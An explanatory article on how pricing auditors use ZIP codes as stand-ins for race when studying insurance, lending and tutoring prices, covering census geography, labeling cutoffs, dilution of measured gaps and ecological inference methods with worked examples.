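# ZIP codes as stand-ins for race in pricing audits, and what they can show about people and companies

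## Why pricing auditors use ZIP codes in place of race

A pricing audit is a study of whether a company charges some groups of people more than others. The groups are usually defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic, such as race, that the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. For US credit, protected attributes include race or color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, according to *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of the examination manual of the FDIC, a federal bank regulator.

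Auditors rarely have a list of each customer's race and price, which would let them make the basic comparison in an afternoon. But they can often find out where customers live, or what a company would charge at a given address, and the Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of small areas. So they use the racial make-up of an area in place of a person's race. An area used this way, or a fact about its residents, is called a geographic proxy. US audits of car and home insurance commonly use the ZIP code.

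### Why the race data are missing

In credit, data on race is missing because of the law. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, forbids a creditor to ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). The idea is that a lender who does not know an applicant's race is less likely to act on it. Critics reply that the ban makes discrimination harder to find. GAO's *Fair Lending* (2008), a report by the audit office of Congress, records both positions.

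Mortgages are the main exception. Since 1977, federal rules have required lenders to collect race or national origin on home-purchase loans and refinancings, and in 1989 Congress added race to the data lenders must gather under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Government Monitoring Information Requirements Under the HMDA and the ECOA*. Regulation B also lets a lender ask about race to test its own compliance. Lenders have until January 1, 2028, to comply with a similar collection requirement for small-business loans, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules*. Studies of mortgage rates can therefore use recorded race, which is generally unavailable for car loans.

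Race data is missing in insurance for a different reason. "Insurance companies do not collect information about race or income," a representative of NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, told a regulator's hearing (Insurance Journal, 2007). The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, another trade group, says the same in *The Fairest Way to Reduce Insurance Costs Is to Decrease Crashes* and adds that every state forbids insurers to price by race. In *Addressing Systemic Racism in Insurance*, the consumer advocate Birnbaum (2020) quotes model legislation that lets insurers classify risks in any way except by race, color, creed or national origin. Illinois law prohibits unfair discrimination because of race between people of the same risk class, according to a presentation from the state regulators' association NAIC (2024).

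Those provisions restrict how insurers may use race. Unlike Regulation B, their wording does not ban asking about it, so the claim that insurers have no race data rests largely on the companies' own account. The Consumer Federation of America (2023), an association of consumer groups, urged a regulator to ask insurers whether any of their divisions hold such data. The answer makes little difference to outside auditors, who would not get to see the data anyway.

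### From an address to a price

Outside auditors also can't get customers' actual bills, so they use test quotes, the prices a company would charge one fixed, invented customer at different addresses. In ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, the best-known study of this kind, the customer was a 30-year-old woman with a safe driving record. In *Redlined*, Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues (2026) fixed over 150 characteristics of a homeowner, house and policy, including a $350,000 replacement value, an average credit score and a house age of 20 years. They bought 216,151 of these quotes, covering 32,978 ZIP codes, from Quadrant Information Services, which builds them from the rates insurers file with state regulators.

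Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, describe what happens here with a function. A pricing rule *f* takes a list of details *z* and returns a price *f(z)*, and the same details always return the same price. Now split *z* into the address *a* and everything else about the customer, *d*. A test-quote audit holds *d* still and changes only *a*. The difference

*f(d, a₁) − f(d, a₂)*

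is then the effect of address on this one customer's price. Another customer, with another *d*, may face a larger or smaller difference between the same two addresses.

A pricing rule usually uses the address through a rating territory, which is a set of places to which an insurer applies the same location factor. A territory may be as small as a census tract or as large as a city, and an insurer can use different territories for different parts of one policy. For example, since 1972 Illinois has required insurers to use a single territory within Chicago for bodily injury coverage, but they may still vary the rate for property damage by neighborhood. ProPublica found in a 2016 filing that Geico's base rate for property damage was $753 a year in ZIP code 60612 and $376 in 60657.

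The insurer then adjusts the base rate for age, driving record and other factors. Suppose those adjustments halve the rate for a careful driver and double it for a reckless one. The difference between the two neighborhoods would be about $190 for the careful driver and about $750 for the reckless one, even though the same two base rates apply to both drivers. Any dollar gap an auditor reports therefore depends on the hypothetical customer the auditor used.

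Auditors also differ in how they analyze the quotes. ProPublica kept each insurer's prices separate. Cornelissen and colleagues averaged the quotes of roughly six large insurers in each state, weighting them by market share, to get one typical price per ZIP code. That average is useful for studying the prices neighborhoods face, but it cannot show how any individual company sets its prices.

### From redlining complaints to ZIP code audits

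Complaints about redlining are much older than the data on it. Redlining means cutting whole neighborhoods off from affordable loans or insurance because of their residents' race. In 1940 Thurgood Marshall, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote to a friend that the insurer Travelers had refused him car insurance because he lived in a "congested area", meaning Harlem. ProPublica reports this and also that Black insurance brokers in Chicago protested against a "color tax" around 1970, after insurers had divided the city into four rating territories. State regulators took up redlining in the same period, according to NAIC's *Race and Insurance*. In 1978 Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, gave Congress the prices that the same good driver would pay in two different places, which were in effect test quotes.

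These critics lacked a record of insurers' losses by neighborhood. After the 1992 Los Angeles riots, several congressional committees sought one, but in 1994 the General Accounting Office told Congress that the available data were insufficient. Birnbaum obtained ZIP-level records for Texas and published a report on them in 1997; the insurers sued, calling the information a trade secret. Twenty years later ProPublica, working with Consumer Reports, compared test quotes for car insurance with claims data from four states. In 2026, Cornelissen and colleagues studied home insurance nationwide. The same year, Huang and Hooker used quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers to work out how an auditor should test a price gap statistically, and Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, in *B-Fair*, tested a measure of fairness between individuals on ProPublica's data.

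### Two roles for one ZIP code

In these studies geography does two separate jobs, and arguments about one often get taken for arguments about the other.

Insurers use ZIP codes as an input to the price. Where neighborhoods are segregated, a location factor can sort customers partly by race even if the insurer never looks at race, and critics call such a factor a proxy. How closely a factor must be linked to race to count as a proxy is unsettled, and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a *California Law Review* article on how courts, scholars and programmers use the term, finds no agreed definition. Insurers defend the input as a measure of risk. A vice president of an insurance trade association told ProPublica that territorial rating is "a way of taking into account the conditions under which you are driving." NAMIC's *Matching Rate to Risk* also reports the industry's reply that higher risk,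 not redlining, explains the higher premiums in some areas.

Auditors use ZIP codes to measure race. They look up the racial makeup of the people who live in each ZIP code (strictly, in its ZCTA, the Census Bureau's approximation of the ZIP code) and label the area accordingly.

Companies can use location to set prices, and auditors can use it to guess race, but either can happen without the other. A lender might ignore addresses when it sets interest rates, while an auditor uses borrowers' addresses to guess their race. A mortgage lender might price by neighborhood, while an auditor has each borrower's recorded race and doesn't need to guess. In a test-quote audit, however, the ZIP code both affects the price and determines the race label. Two next-door neighbors of different races get the same quote and the same label by design, so the audit can't detect any difference between them.

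Adding information about individuals does not necessarily remove the overlap. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) matched North Carolina voters to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. They then compared the race voters reported with the race inferred from their names and addresses by a statistical method (BISG or a similar one). When race is inferred this way, where a voter lives affects both the premium matched to them and the race assigned to them.

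An insurer can defend using ZIP codes to set prices by showing that they predict crashes, but that doesn't show how well the racial label an auditor gives a ZIP code describes its residents. If a critic shows that the label is crude, the auditor's measurement is weaker, though the location factor may still be unfair.

### Three questions

Area-based audits get quoted in answer to three different questions:

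- The area question: do areas with more minority residents face higher prices? The quantity at stake is the area gap, the difference between average prices in areas with different group labels.
- The individual question: do minority individuals pay more? This concerns the group gap, the difference between the average prices that people of two groups face.
- The company question: does a given company charge people more because of race, whether by using race itself or by picking a stand-in for it?

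An invented town with two ZIP codes (East and West), one insurer and 200 drivers shows how the answers can differ. The insurer charges more in East than in West and takes $200 off for low mileage. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every minority driver qualifies for the discount and no white driver does. The test quote is for a customer with ordinary mileage.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
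| Minority drivers | 60 | 20 |
| White drivers | 40 | 80 |
| Test quote | $1,100 | $1,000 |
| Each minority driver pays | $900 | $800 |
| Each white driver pays | $1,100 | $1,000 |

The same customer pays $100 more in the ZIP code where most drivers are minorities, so the answer to the area question is yes. The answer to the individual question is no, because minority drivers pay $875 on average, (60 × 900 + 20 × 800) / 80, while white drivers pay about $1,033, (40 × 1,100 + 80 × 1,000) / 120.

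The table can't show whether the insurer priced by race. The insurer may have set the location factor from its claims records because claims in East cost it $100 more per car. Or claims may cost the same in both places, and a manager raised the factor for East because of who lives there. The table would be identical in both cases. In the second case, the insurer has priced by race, even though its minority customers still pay less on average than its white customers and 40 white drivers in East also pay the surcharge.

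Legal terms make the company question even less clear. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group can count as discrimination even if the company never used race. Not all regulators apply the doctrine. In April 2026 the CFPB finalized a rule that ends its use under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Insurance law uses a different test. One model act that Birnbaum quotes defines an "unfairly discriminatory" rate as one that the insurer cannot justify actuarially, that is, by expected losses. This test does not depend on race, so a rate can pass it even if it falls much harder on one race. An insurer that denies unfair discrimination may therefore not be contradicting an advocate who alleges discrimination.

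In practice, these questions get mixed together, as in the publicity for *Redlined*. In its methods appendix, the Consumer Federation of America states that the units of observation are ZIP codes and that the study examines inequality between neighborhoods, not individuals, which is the area question. But the headline of the press release, Consumer Federation of America's *Black and Hispanic Homeowners Pay Hundreds of Dollars More Annually* (2026), answers the individual question. Further down, one of the report's authors answers the company question for the whole industry, describing a "pattern of racial discrimination by insurance companies". The appendix, however, cautions that the regression models do not prove a causal link between a neighborhood's racial make-up and the cost of insuring a home there.

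## Turning a ZIP code into a group label

To link a ZIP code to race, an auditor matches it to a census area, looks up the area's racial make-up, either gives the area a group label or keeps the percentage, and decides how much weight to give each area. Auditors have handled all of these steps differently, and the differences can change the result.

### From mail routes to census areas

The Postal Service introduced ZIP codes in 1963 to organize mail delivery. A ZIP code is a set of delivery routes and has no boundary of its own, so the Census Bureau publishes racial make-up by ZIP Code Tabulation Area (ZCTA) instead, as it explains in *How can I find data for ZIP Codes on data.census.gov?*

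The Bureau builds ZCTAs out of census blocks. It assigns each block with housing to the ZCTA for the most common ZIP code among the block's addresses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *ZIP Code Tabulation Areas (ZCTAs)*. If a block has 60 homes in one ZIP code and 40 in another, all 100 households count toward the make-up of the first ZIP code, although an insurer would quote 40 of them the second ZIP code's price.

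Some valid ZIP codes have no ZIP Code Tabulation Area (ZCTA). The current ZCTAs use ZIP codes as of January 1, 2020, so newer ones have no match. A ZCTA can be made up of several separate pieces or a single institution. It can also cross a state line, which matters because each state regulates insurance separately. Addresses end up in the wrong ZCTA only on blocks that two or more ZIP codes share, so this error is probably small in most places.

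### Attaching a racial make-up

The percentages usually come from the American Community Survey, an ongoing sample survey by the Census Bureau. Its results for small areas are published as five-year estimates, which can be out of date. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* used estimates for 2010 to 2014 to label ZIP codes in an analysis of 2017 premiums.

Estimates of a ZIP code's racial makeup also carry sampling error. If a simple random sample reached 100 people in a ZIP code and 48 were non-white, the true share could easily be anywhere from 38% to 58%, so the ZIP code could fall on either side of a 50% cutoff. *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, a 2015 study of online tutoring prices by Larson, Mattu and Angwin, left out 6,252 of the country's 33,144 ZCTAs, nearly a fifth, because of large sampling errors or missing data.

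A bigger worry is that a company's customers in a ZIP code may differ from the people who live there. An insurer might sell mainly to the white residents of a mostly Black ZIP code, and the auditor would still label its prices there as minority prices. In its study of homeowners insurance, the Consumer Federation of America counted households, including renters, who don't buy that product. Where most Black households rent and most white households own, a ZIP code can be labeled "Black" even though most of the buyers are white. The census table the study used covers owners and renters, so counting only owners would have come closer to the people who buy the insurance.

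California has a partial check on this. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 10 § 2646.6*, insurers must ask new policyholders for their race on a detachable form, which customers may leave blank, and keep the answers by ZIP code. The rule also undercuts the industry's general claim that insurers collect no race data.

### Label or percentage

Most area-level audits turn the percentage into a label. In Illinois and Missouri, ProPublica called a ZIP code "minority" if more than 50% of residents were non-white, meaning anyone other than a non-Hispanic white person. In Texas, it set the threshold at 66%. It chose the lower threshold in Illinois and Missouri to get a large enough sample, not because of how segregated those states are.

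For California, ProPublica used the list of "underserved" ZIP codes in the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner's Report on Underserved Communities*. The report lists a ZIP code if it meets all three of its criteria, which cover race, income and uninsured driving. The Consumer Federation of America labels each ZIP code with the race of its largest group of households, and in its example of a "white" ZIP code, 37% of households are white.

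A ZIP code that is 37% white gets these labels:

| Auditor and place | Test | Label |
|---|---|---|
| ProPublica, Illinois and Missouri | More than 50% non-white | Minority |
| ProPublica, Texas | More than 66% non-white | Not minority |
| ProPublica, California | At least two-thirds minority, per capita income below the state median, and a share of uninsured drivers ten percentage points above the state average | Not underserved, however poor it is |
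| Consumer Federation of America, nationwide | Largest group of households | White, if no other group exceeds 37% |

The Consumer Federation labels each ZIP code by its largest group, so it can call a ZIP code "predominantly Black" when Black households make up only 40% of it. This method produces 28,756 white ZIP codes, 1,444 Black ones and 1,364 Hispanic ones. One advantage is that it separates Black and Hispanic areas, which a "non-white" label would combine with Asian areas.

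California's "underserved" label combines several measures, so a price gap between underserved ZIP codes and the rest could reflect income or uninsured driving as well as race. The comparison group also includes heavily minority ZIP codes with middling incomes. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017), which reanalyzed ProPublica's data, found that only 33% of ZIP codes over 60% minority were underserved. The list of underserved ZIP codes also changes from year to year. The California Department of Insurance added 13 ZIP codes and removed 12 in 2004, then added 5 and removed 7 in 2005.

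Ritov and colleagues also measured what a cutoff does to a verdict. For nine insurers in California, they tested whether quotes were related to race among ZIP codes with similar insurance losses. They ran the test once with the minority percentage and once with the underserved label. Eight insurers got the same verdict both ways. Progressive did not: the percentage gave a p-value below 0.001, which is strong evidence of a link, and the label gave 0.365, which is none. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if no link existed, and researchers commonly look for a value below 0.05.)

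They then tried nine cutoffs on Progressive's quotes. They found a link at 40%, 50%, 60% and 90% minority, but not at 10%, 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%. The p-value was 0.778 with a 20% cutoff and below 0.001 with a 50% cutoff. The results vary partly because a cutoff ignores price differences among the ZIP codes on the same side of it. Moving the cutoff also changes how many ZIP codes fall on each side, which affects the p-value even if the dollar gap stays the same. An auditor who tried several cutoffs and published one could therefore have reported either verdict from the same quotes.

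### How much each area counts

An average that counts every ZIP code once can differ a lot from one weighted by households, because ZIP codes vary so much in size. In the Consumer Federation's data, the largest has almost twelve times the average number of households and the smallest has close to none. The federation weighted its price averages by households. The note under its table of descriptive statistics describes those figures as weighted too, but the 4.38% share of Black ZIP codes in the table is a plain count, 1,444 out of 32,978. It doesn't show how many households live in those ZIP codes.

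The natural way to average one company's prices is to weight each ZIP code by the number of customers the company has there, but outsiders rarely have those counts. Ritov and colleagues had to assume that one insurer covered the same number of cars in every ZIP code, which they call "clearly unrealistic". Under that assumption, the insurer's minority customers paid $1.65 more for property damage coverage than predicted from losses, and its white customers paid $1.54 less.

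### What mixed areas do to a gap

Few ZIP codes contain only one group, and the mixing distorts the measured price gap. Suppose minority residents pay $110 and white residents pay $100, wherever they live. A ZIP code that is 55% minority then averages $105.50, and one that is 45% minority averages $104.50. An auditor using a 50% cutoff labels the first ZIP code minority and the second white, and finds a gap of $1, although the true gap is $10. If the minority shares were 80% and 10%, the averages would be $108 and $101, and the measured gap would be $7.

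In general, let *g* be the true gap, and let *s*ₘ and *s*ᵥᵥ be the average minority shares of the ZIP codes labeled minority and white. Then

*area gap = (s*ₘ* − s*ᵥᵥ*) × g*

as long as *g* is the same everywhere and prices don't otherwise vary by area. Xin and colleagues derive the same result for any number of groups. The estimated average for each label is a mixture of the true group averages, in proportion to the people who actually carry that label.

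Figures from Illinois put rough bounds on this dilution. Huang and Hooker count 104 minority ZIP codes out of 923, with an average minority share of 19% across all 923 and a maximum of 99%. The minority ZIP codes must therefore average between 50% and 99% minority. For the overall average to be 19%, the others must average about 15% at the low end of that range and about 9% at the high end. The multiplier in the formula is then between roughly 0.35 and 0.9, so a uniform $10 gap between residents would appear as a gap of about $3.50 to $9.

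An auditor who keeps the percentages can undo the dilution in the example. Dividing the $1 gap by the difference in shares, 0.10, gives the original $10 gap. But this works only because each group pays the same in both ZIP codes, which ZIP code averages alone can't confirm.

Test quotes create the opposite problem, because everyone in a ZIP code gets the same quote. If the 55% and 45% minority ZIP codes from the earlier example have equal populations and quotes of $110 and $100, respectively, the gap between the areas is $10. But minority and white residents are spread almost evenly across the two ZIP codes, so their average quotes are $105.50 and $104.50, and the labels exaggerate the $1 gap between the groups tenfold.

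*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example with loans. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighborhood that is 70% white and no one in a poor neighborhood that is 30% white. (White and minority replace the paper's terms, "advantaged" and "disadvantaged.") If the neighborhoods are the same size, the lender approves 70% of white applicants and 30% of minority applicants, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who labels each neighborhood by its majority finds a gap of 100 points. When Chen and colleagues used only location to infer race in real mortgage applications, cutoff labels generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the cutoff.

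Their alternative is to split each area's weight between the groups. A ZIP code that is 80% minority contributes 80% of its weight to the minority average and 20% to the white average. Larson and colleagues took much the same approach in the tutoring study, comparing where people lived without labeling any ZIP code. They found that Asians were 1.8 times as likely as non-Asians to live where the company charged one of its higher prices.

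For test quotes, splitting the weight gives the right group gap, $1 in the example above. For actual bills, it can make dilution worse. If minority residents pay $110 and white residents pay $100 everywhere, applying the method to the average bills in the 55% and 45% ZIP codes gives a gap of ten cents instead of $10. Whether labels shrink or inflate a gap therefore depends on whether prices differ within ZIP codes or between them.

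### Boundaries and area size

Redrawing ZIP code areas, or making them larger or smaller, can change the results. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Jafta and colleagues trace it to work by Openshaw in 1983, and they distinguish a zoning effect, from where the boundaries run, from a scaling effect, caused by the size of the areas.

An invented square of four neighborhoods, with equal populations, shows both. Each cell gives the minority share and the average price:

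| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| North | 90%, $110 | 30%, $90 |
| South | 70%, $110 | 10%, $100 |

If one ZIP code covers the western half of the square and another covers the eastern half, the western one is 80% minority and its prices average $110, while the eastern one is 20% minority and its prices average $95. The average price is $15 higher in the mostly minority ZIP code. If the ZIP codes cover the northern and southern halves instead, the northern one is 60% minority and averages $100, while the southern one is 40% minority and averages $105. The average is now $5 lower in the mostly minority ZIP code, although nobody's price has changed. If a single ZIP code covered the whole square, there would be no second ZIP code to compare it with.

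The effect also appears in real models. Jafta and colleagues cite a 2022 study by He and others in which models of the same accuracy had a wide range of fairness results, depending on how the map was divided.

Jafta and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by replacing fixed areas with a smooth surface that estimates the chance of minority status at every point. Their Chicago test only partly avoids it, because they place each ZIP code's data at its center and fit the surface to the same 50% minority labels that ProPublica used. The original boundaries therefore still shape the result, and the surface can't recover differences within a ZIP code that averaging has removed.

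Smaller areas are another option. The U.S. Census Bureau counts three main candidates for 2020. Dividing the country's 140.5 million housing units, a figure from MBA NewsLink's *The New Census Figures*, by the number of areas gives their average size:

| Area | Number in the United States | Average housing units |
|---|---|---|
| ZCTA | 33,642 | about 4,180 |
| Census tract | 84,414 | about 1,660 |
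| Block group | 239,780 | about 590 |

Tracts and block groups are also more uniform in population, because the Bureau draws them for statistics rather than mail delivery. Its guidelines call for 1,200 to 8,000 people in a tract and 600 to 3,000 in a block group.

Smaller areas tend to be less mixed. A tract's minority share is the average of the shares in its block groups, so a tract that is half minority may consist of one block group that is 90% minority and another that is 10%. Separating them reduces the dilution, but block-group percentages have more sampling error because each is based on fewer survey answers. The auditor also needs street addresses, and if the insurer sets its location factor by ZIP code, every block group in a ZIP code still gets the same quote.

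## From ZIP code averages to what individuals pay

An area-level audit records the price and racial make-up of each ZIP code. If everyone in a ZIP code pays the same price, an auditor can calculate the price gap between racial groups directly from these figures. But when neighbors pay different prices, the same figures are consistent with a wide range of gaps, and the auditor can choose among them only by making an assumption that goes beyond the data. Statisticians call this step from area averages to individuals ecological inference, and they have argued about it since 1950.

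### When everyone in a ZIP code pays the same price

Suppose a product costs $120 in a ZIP code with 600 Black and 400 white customers, and $100 in a ZIP code with 100 Black and 900 white customers. Black customers then pay an average of

(600 × 120 + 100 × 100) / 700 = $117.14

and white customers pay an average of

(400 × 120 + 900 × 100) / 1,300 = $106.15.

The group gap is $10.99. This calculation uses the earlier method of splitting each ZIP code's weight between the groups, which works for any number of ZIP codes and groups. About 86% of the Black customers live in the expensive ZIP code, compared with 31% of the white customers. Multiplying that 55-percentage-point difference by the $20 difference in price gives the whole gap. If the same percentage of each group lived in the expensive ZIP code, the gap would be zero, however much the two prices differed.

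The Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, charged different prices for online tutoring in different ZIP codes. Its website asked visitors for a ZIP code before showing them a price. For *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, four Harvard students, Vafa, Haigh and colleagues, entered 33,000 ZIP codes and found three different prices. Prices differed even within the small city of Binghamton, New York, where 24 hours of private tutoring cost $2,760 in ZIP codes 13901 and 13905 and $3,000 in 13903 and 13904, according to Harvard Gazette's *When Your ZIP Code Costs You More*.

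Larson and colleagues at ProPublica improved the students' program and collected the prices again in July and August 2015. They focused on the most expensive package, Premier, which cost $6,600, $7,200, $7,800 or $8,400. The higher prices applied in California, the Northeast, most of Illinois and Wisconsin, Houston, and Cheyenne, Wyoming. The top price applied in most of the New York City region. As mentioned earlier, Asians were 1.8 times as likely as non-Asians to live in areas with one of the higher prices. Fortune (2015) reported that Asian Americans made up 4.9% of the US population but more than 8% of the people in areas with the top price.

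The ratio of 1.8 doesn't measure how many dollars more Asians would pay on average. If 18% of Asians and 10% of other people faced a price $600 above everyone else's, the ratio would be 1.8 and the average gap would be $48. If the figures were 72% and 40%, the ratio would still be 1.8, but the average gap would be $192. The study also counted residents, not families shopping for tutoring.

Income could also have explained the pattern, because people in high-income areas were about twice as likely as others to face a higher price. Larson and colleagues checked this by splitting the areas at the national median household income. Asians were 2.2 times as likely as non-Asians to face a higher price in the poorer areas and 1.4 times as likely in the richer ones, so income explains at most part of the pattern. ProPublica's news story applied the 1.8 figure to customers in areas with many Asian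 residents, but the figure compares Asian and non-Asian people wherever they live.

The company said it based regional prices on its costs and local competition, and it called any difference in impact "incidental". In a statement quoted by Fortune, it added that the expensive areas also had disproportionate numbers of journalists, finance workers, Democratic voters and any other group concentrated in places like New York City. Larson and colleagues reran the analysis without New York City and got consistent results, so the city alone can't explain the pattern, though other high-priced regions still could.

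None of this shows what the company intended. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), a law professor, suggests in *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* that the company may have tried different prices in different places and kept the higher ones where people went on buying. A company could end up charging Asians more this way without ever looking at race, but one that set out to charge them more could produce the same map. The study is good evidence of a gap between groups in the prices people would see, and ProPublica's *When Big Data Becomes Bad Data* presents that gap as an example of possible inadvertent bias.

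### When neighbors pay different prices

Car insurance customers in one ZIP code pay different amounts because they have different cars, driving records and policies. Even an auditor who had the average bill for each ZIP code would not know the average for each racial group within it.

Let *A* be the average price in a ZIP code and *s* the minority share of its customers. Let *m* and *w* be the average prices that minority and white customers pay there. Then

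*A = s × m + (1 − s) × w*

The auditor knows *A* and *s*, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. The equation still rules some answers out, as Duncan and Davis pointed out in 1953. Take a ZIP code where the average price is $110, 60% of customers are minorities, and nobody pays less than $80 or more than $150. Rearranging gives

*m = (110 − 0.4 × w) / 0.6*

Minority customers pay least when white customers pay as much as possible. If *w* is $150, *m* is $83.33, so minority customers pay about $67 less than their white neighbors. If *w* is $80, *m* is $130, so they pay $50 more. The average for minority customers could therefore be anything from $83.33 to $130.

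The range shrinks as a ZIP code becomes less mixed. If 95% of the customers were minorities, their average would have to be between $107.89 and $111.58. The white customers in that ZIP code could still average anything from $80 to $150, because there are too few of them to move the overall average much. The auditor gets bounds for a whole state by averaging the ZIP code bounds, weighted by how many members of the group live in each ZIP code. The result is informative only if most of the group lives in places with few people from outside it.

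These methods are usually used to study voting, where a candidate's share of a group's vote can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. An insurance premium has no such ceiling, so the auditor has to pick the $80 and the $150 and defend them, and cautious limits give wide bounds. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monotone Ecological Inference* that the range is often wide even with natural limits.

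### Comparing one ZIP code with another

An auditor who finds that prices rise with a ZIP code's minority share can't reliably infer that minority customers pay more. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) showed how unreliable this kind of inference is, using 1930 census data to compare individuals as well as areas.

About 16% of Black people aged ten or over were illiterate, compared with about 3% of white people. Among individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. When Robinson correlated the percentage of residents who were Black with the percentage who were illiterate, he got 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the Census Bureau's nine regional divisions.

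That increase can happen even if the gap between groups stays the same, because averaging removes the differences between individuals within an area. Robinson's second example is a more serious problem for area data because the correlation changes sign. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3% of people born in the United States, so the individual correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive, at 0.118. Across states it was −0.526, meaning that states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy.

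Robinson explained that an area's totals for two groups don't determine how many people belong to both. New England had 76,000 Black residents aged ten or over and 244,000 illiterate residents of all races. Those totals would be the same if none of the Black residents were illiterate or if all of them were. The census counted 4,000 illiterate Black residents. Robinson concluded that area correlations can't validly stand in for individual ones.

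In 1953 the statistician Leo Goodman described a way to estimate group averages from area averages. For ZIP codes, the method is to plot each one's average price against its minority share and draw the best-fitting straight line. The line's height at a minority share of 0% estimates what white customers pay on average, and its height at 100% estimates what minority customers pay. The slope is the estimated gap between the groups. With two ZIP codes, this is the same as dividing the area gap by the difference in minority shares, which undid the dilution in the earlier example of mixed areas.

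Goodman's regression is reliable if each group's average price is unrelated to the minority share of the ZIP code. This means that white customers in heavily minority ZIP codes pay about the same, on average, as white customers elsewhere, and that minority customers' average price is similarly stable across ZIP codes. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, add that the averages must also be unrelated to the size of the area. Goodman warned against taking it for granted that group averages are constant across areas.

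Kuriwaki and McCartan illustrate the danger with the 1968 presidential election. In North Carolina, the segregationist George Wallace did best in counties with more Black residents, so a straight line fitted to the county results would suggest that Black voters preferred him. But in an academic survey, only 0.3% of Black respondents who reported voting in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. The line slopes upward because white voters were more likely to support Wallace where more of their neighbors were Black.

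The same mistake is easy to make with insurance pricing. When an insurer uses a higher location factor in heavily minority ZIP codes, white customers there pay more than white customers elsewhere. The pricing practice that the auditor wants to study therefore violates Goodman's assumption. Elzayn and colleagues show that if customers of both groups pay more in heavily minority areas, the regression overstates the group gap.

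The line can also extend far beyond the data, since few ZIP codes are entirely minority or entirely white. When Kuriwaki and McCartan used precinct totals from part of a Wisconsin congressional district to estimate the share of Trump voters who backed the Republican House candidate in 2020, the line gave 102%.

### Three answers from the same averages

A small example shows how the quantities that these methods estimate differ. Two ZIP codes have equal numbers of customers, and their minority shares are 20% and 80%. A company charges each customer $100 plus $40 times their ZIP code's minority share, so everyone pays $108 in the first ZIP code and $132 in the second.

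Goodman's regression divides the $24 difference in price by the 0.6 difference in minority share and reports a group gap of $40. It puts white customers at $100 and minority customers at $140, two prices that nobody pays. The actual averages are

minority: 0.2 × 108 + 0.8 × 132 = $127.20

white: 0.8 × 108 + 0.2 × 132 = $112.80

so the true group gap is $14.40. Between neighbors the gap is zero, because the company charges everyone in a ZIP code the same.

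The auditor sees only the averages of $108 and $132, and other pricing rules produce them too:

| Pricing rule | White customers pay (first, second ZIP code) | Minority customers pay (first, second ZIP code) | True group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors pay the same | $108, $132 | $108, $132 | $14.40 |
| Minority customers pay $40 more than white customers everywhere | $100, $100 | $140, $140 | $40.00 |
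| Minority customers pay $30 less than their white neighbors | $114, $156 | $84, $126 | −$4.80 |

Goodman's regression gives $40 every time, which is right only for the second rule. The neighborhood model, proposed by the statistician David Freedman and colleagues in 1991, instead assumes that groups living in the same area pay the same average price. It assigns each customer the average price of their ZIP code and gives $14.40 every time, which is right only for the first rule. Under the third rule, minority customers pay less overall, but both methods show them paying more.

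Elzayn and colleagues show that the two estimates always have a fixed relationship:

*neighborhood estimate = γ × Goodman estimate*

Here γ (gamma) is the variance of the minority share across areas divided by the variance of minority status across individuals. In the example, each ZIP code's share is 0.3 away from the average of 0.5, so the first variance is 0.3² = 0.09. Half of all customers are minorities, so the second is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So γ is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, and 0.36 × $40 is $14.40.

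Gamma measures segregation, from 0 if every ZIP code had the same mix of groups to 1 if every ZIP code contained only one group. An auditor can calculate it from population figures alone. Where segregation is moderate, as in the example, switching methods can nearly triple the reported gap or cut it by almost two-thirds.

For test quotes, which are the same for all neighbors, the neighborhood model is correct and Goodman's slope overstates the gap. For actual bills, the auditor would need to know how much more or less minority customers pay than their white neighbors, which can't be determined from ZIP code averages. In the two-ZIP-code example, if that difference is a fixed amount *d*, the true group gap is $14.40 + 0.64 × *d*.

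Whether the neighborhood model holds also depends on the size of the area. If neighbors pay the same within each ZIP code but prices differ between ZIP codes, minority and white residents of the same county will generally pay different prices on average. Kuriwaki and McCartan note that the model therefore can't generally hold for both small and large areas.

### King's method and a test against known answers

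In 1997 the political scientist Gary King published a method that combines Goodman's regression with the Duncan and Davis bounds. For each area, the possible pairs of group averages lie on a line given by the equation linking *A*, *m* and *w*. King assumed that the true pairs in all the areas come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that no average falls below 0% or above 100%. His method estimates that distribution and uses it to find the most plausible pair on each area's line. The estimates always fall between 0% and 100%, and unlike Goodman's regression, the method gives a separate estimate for each area.

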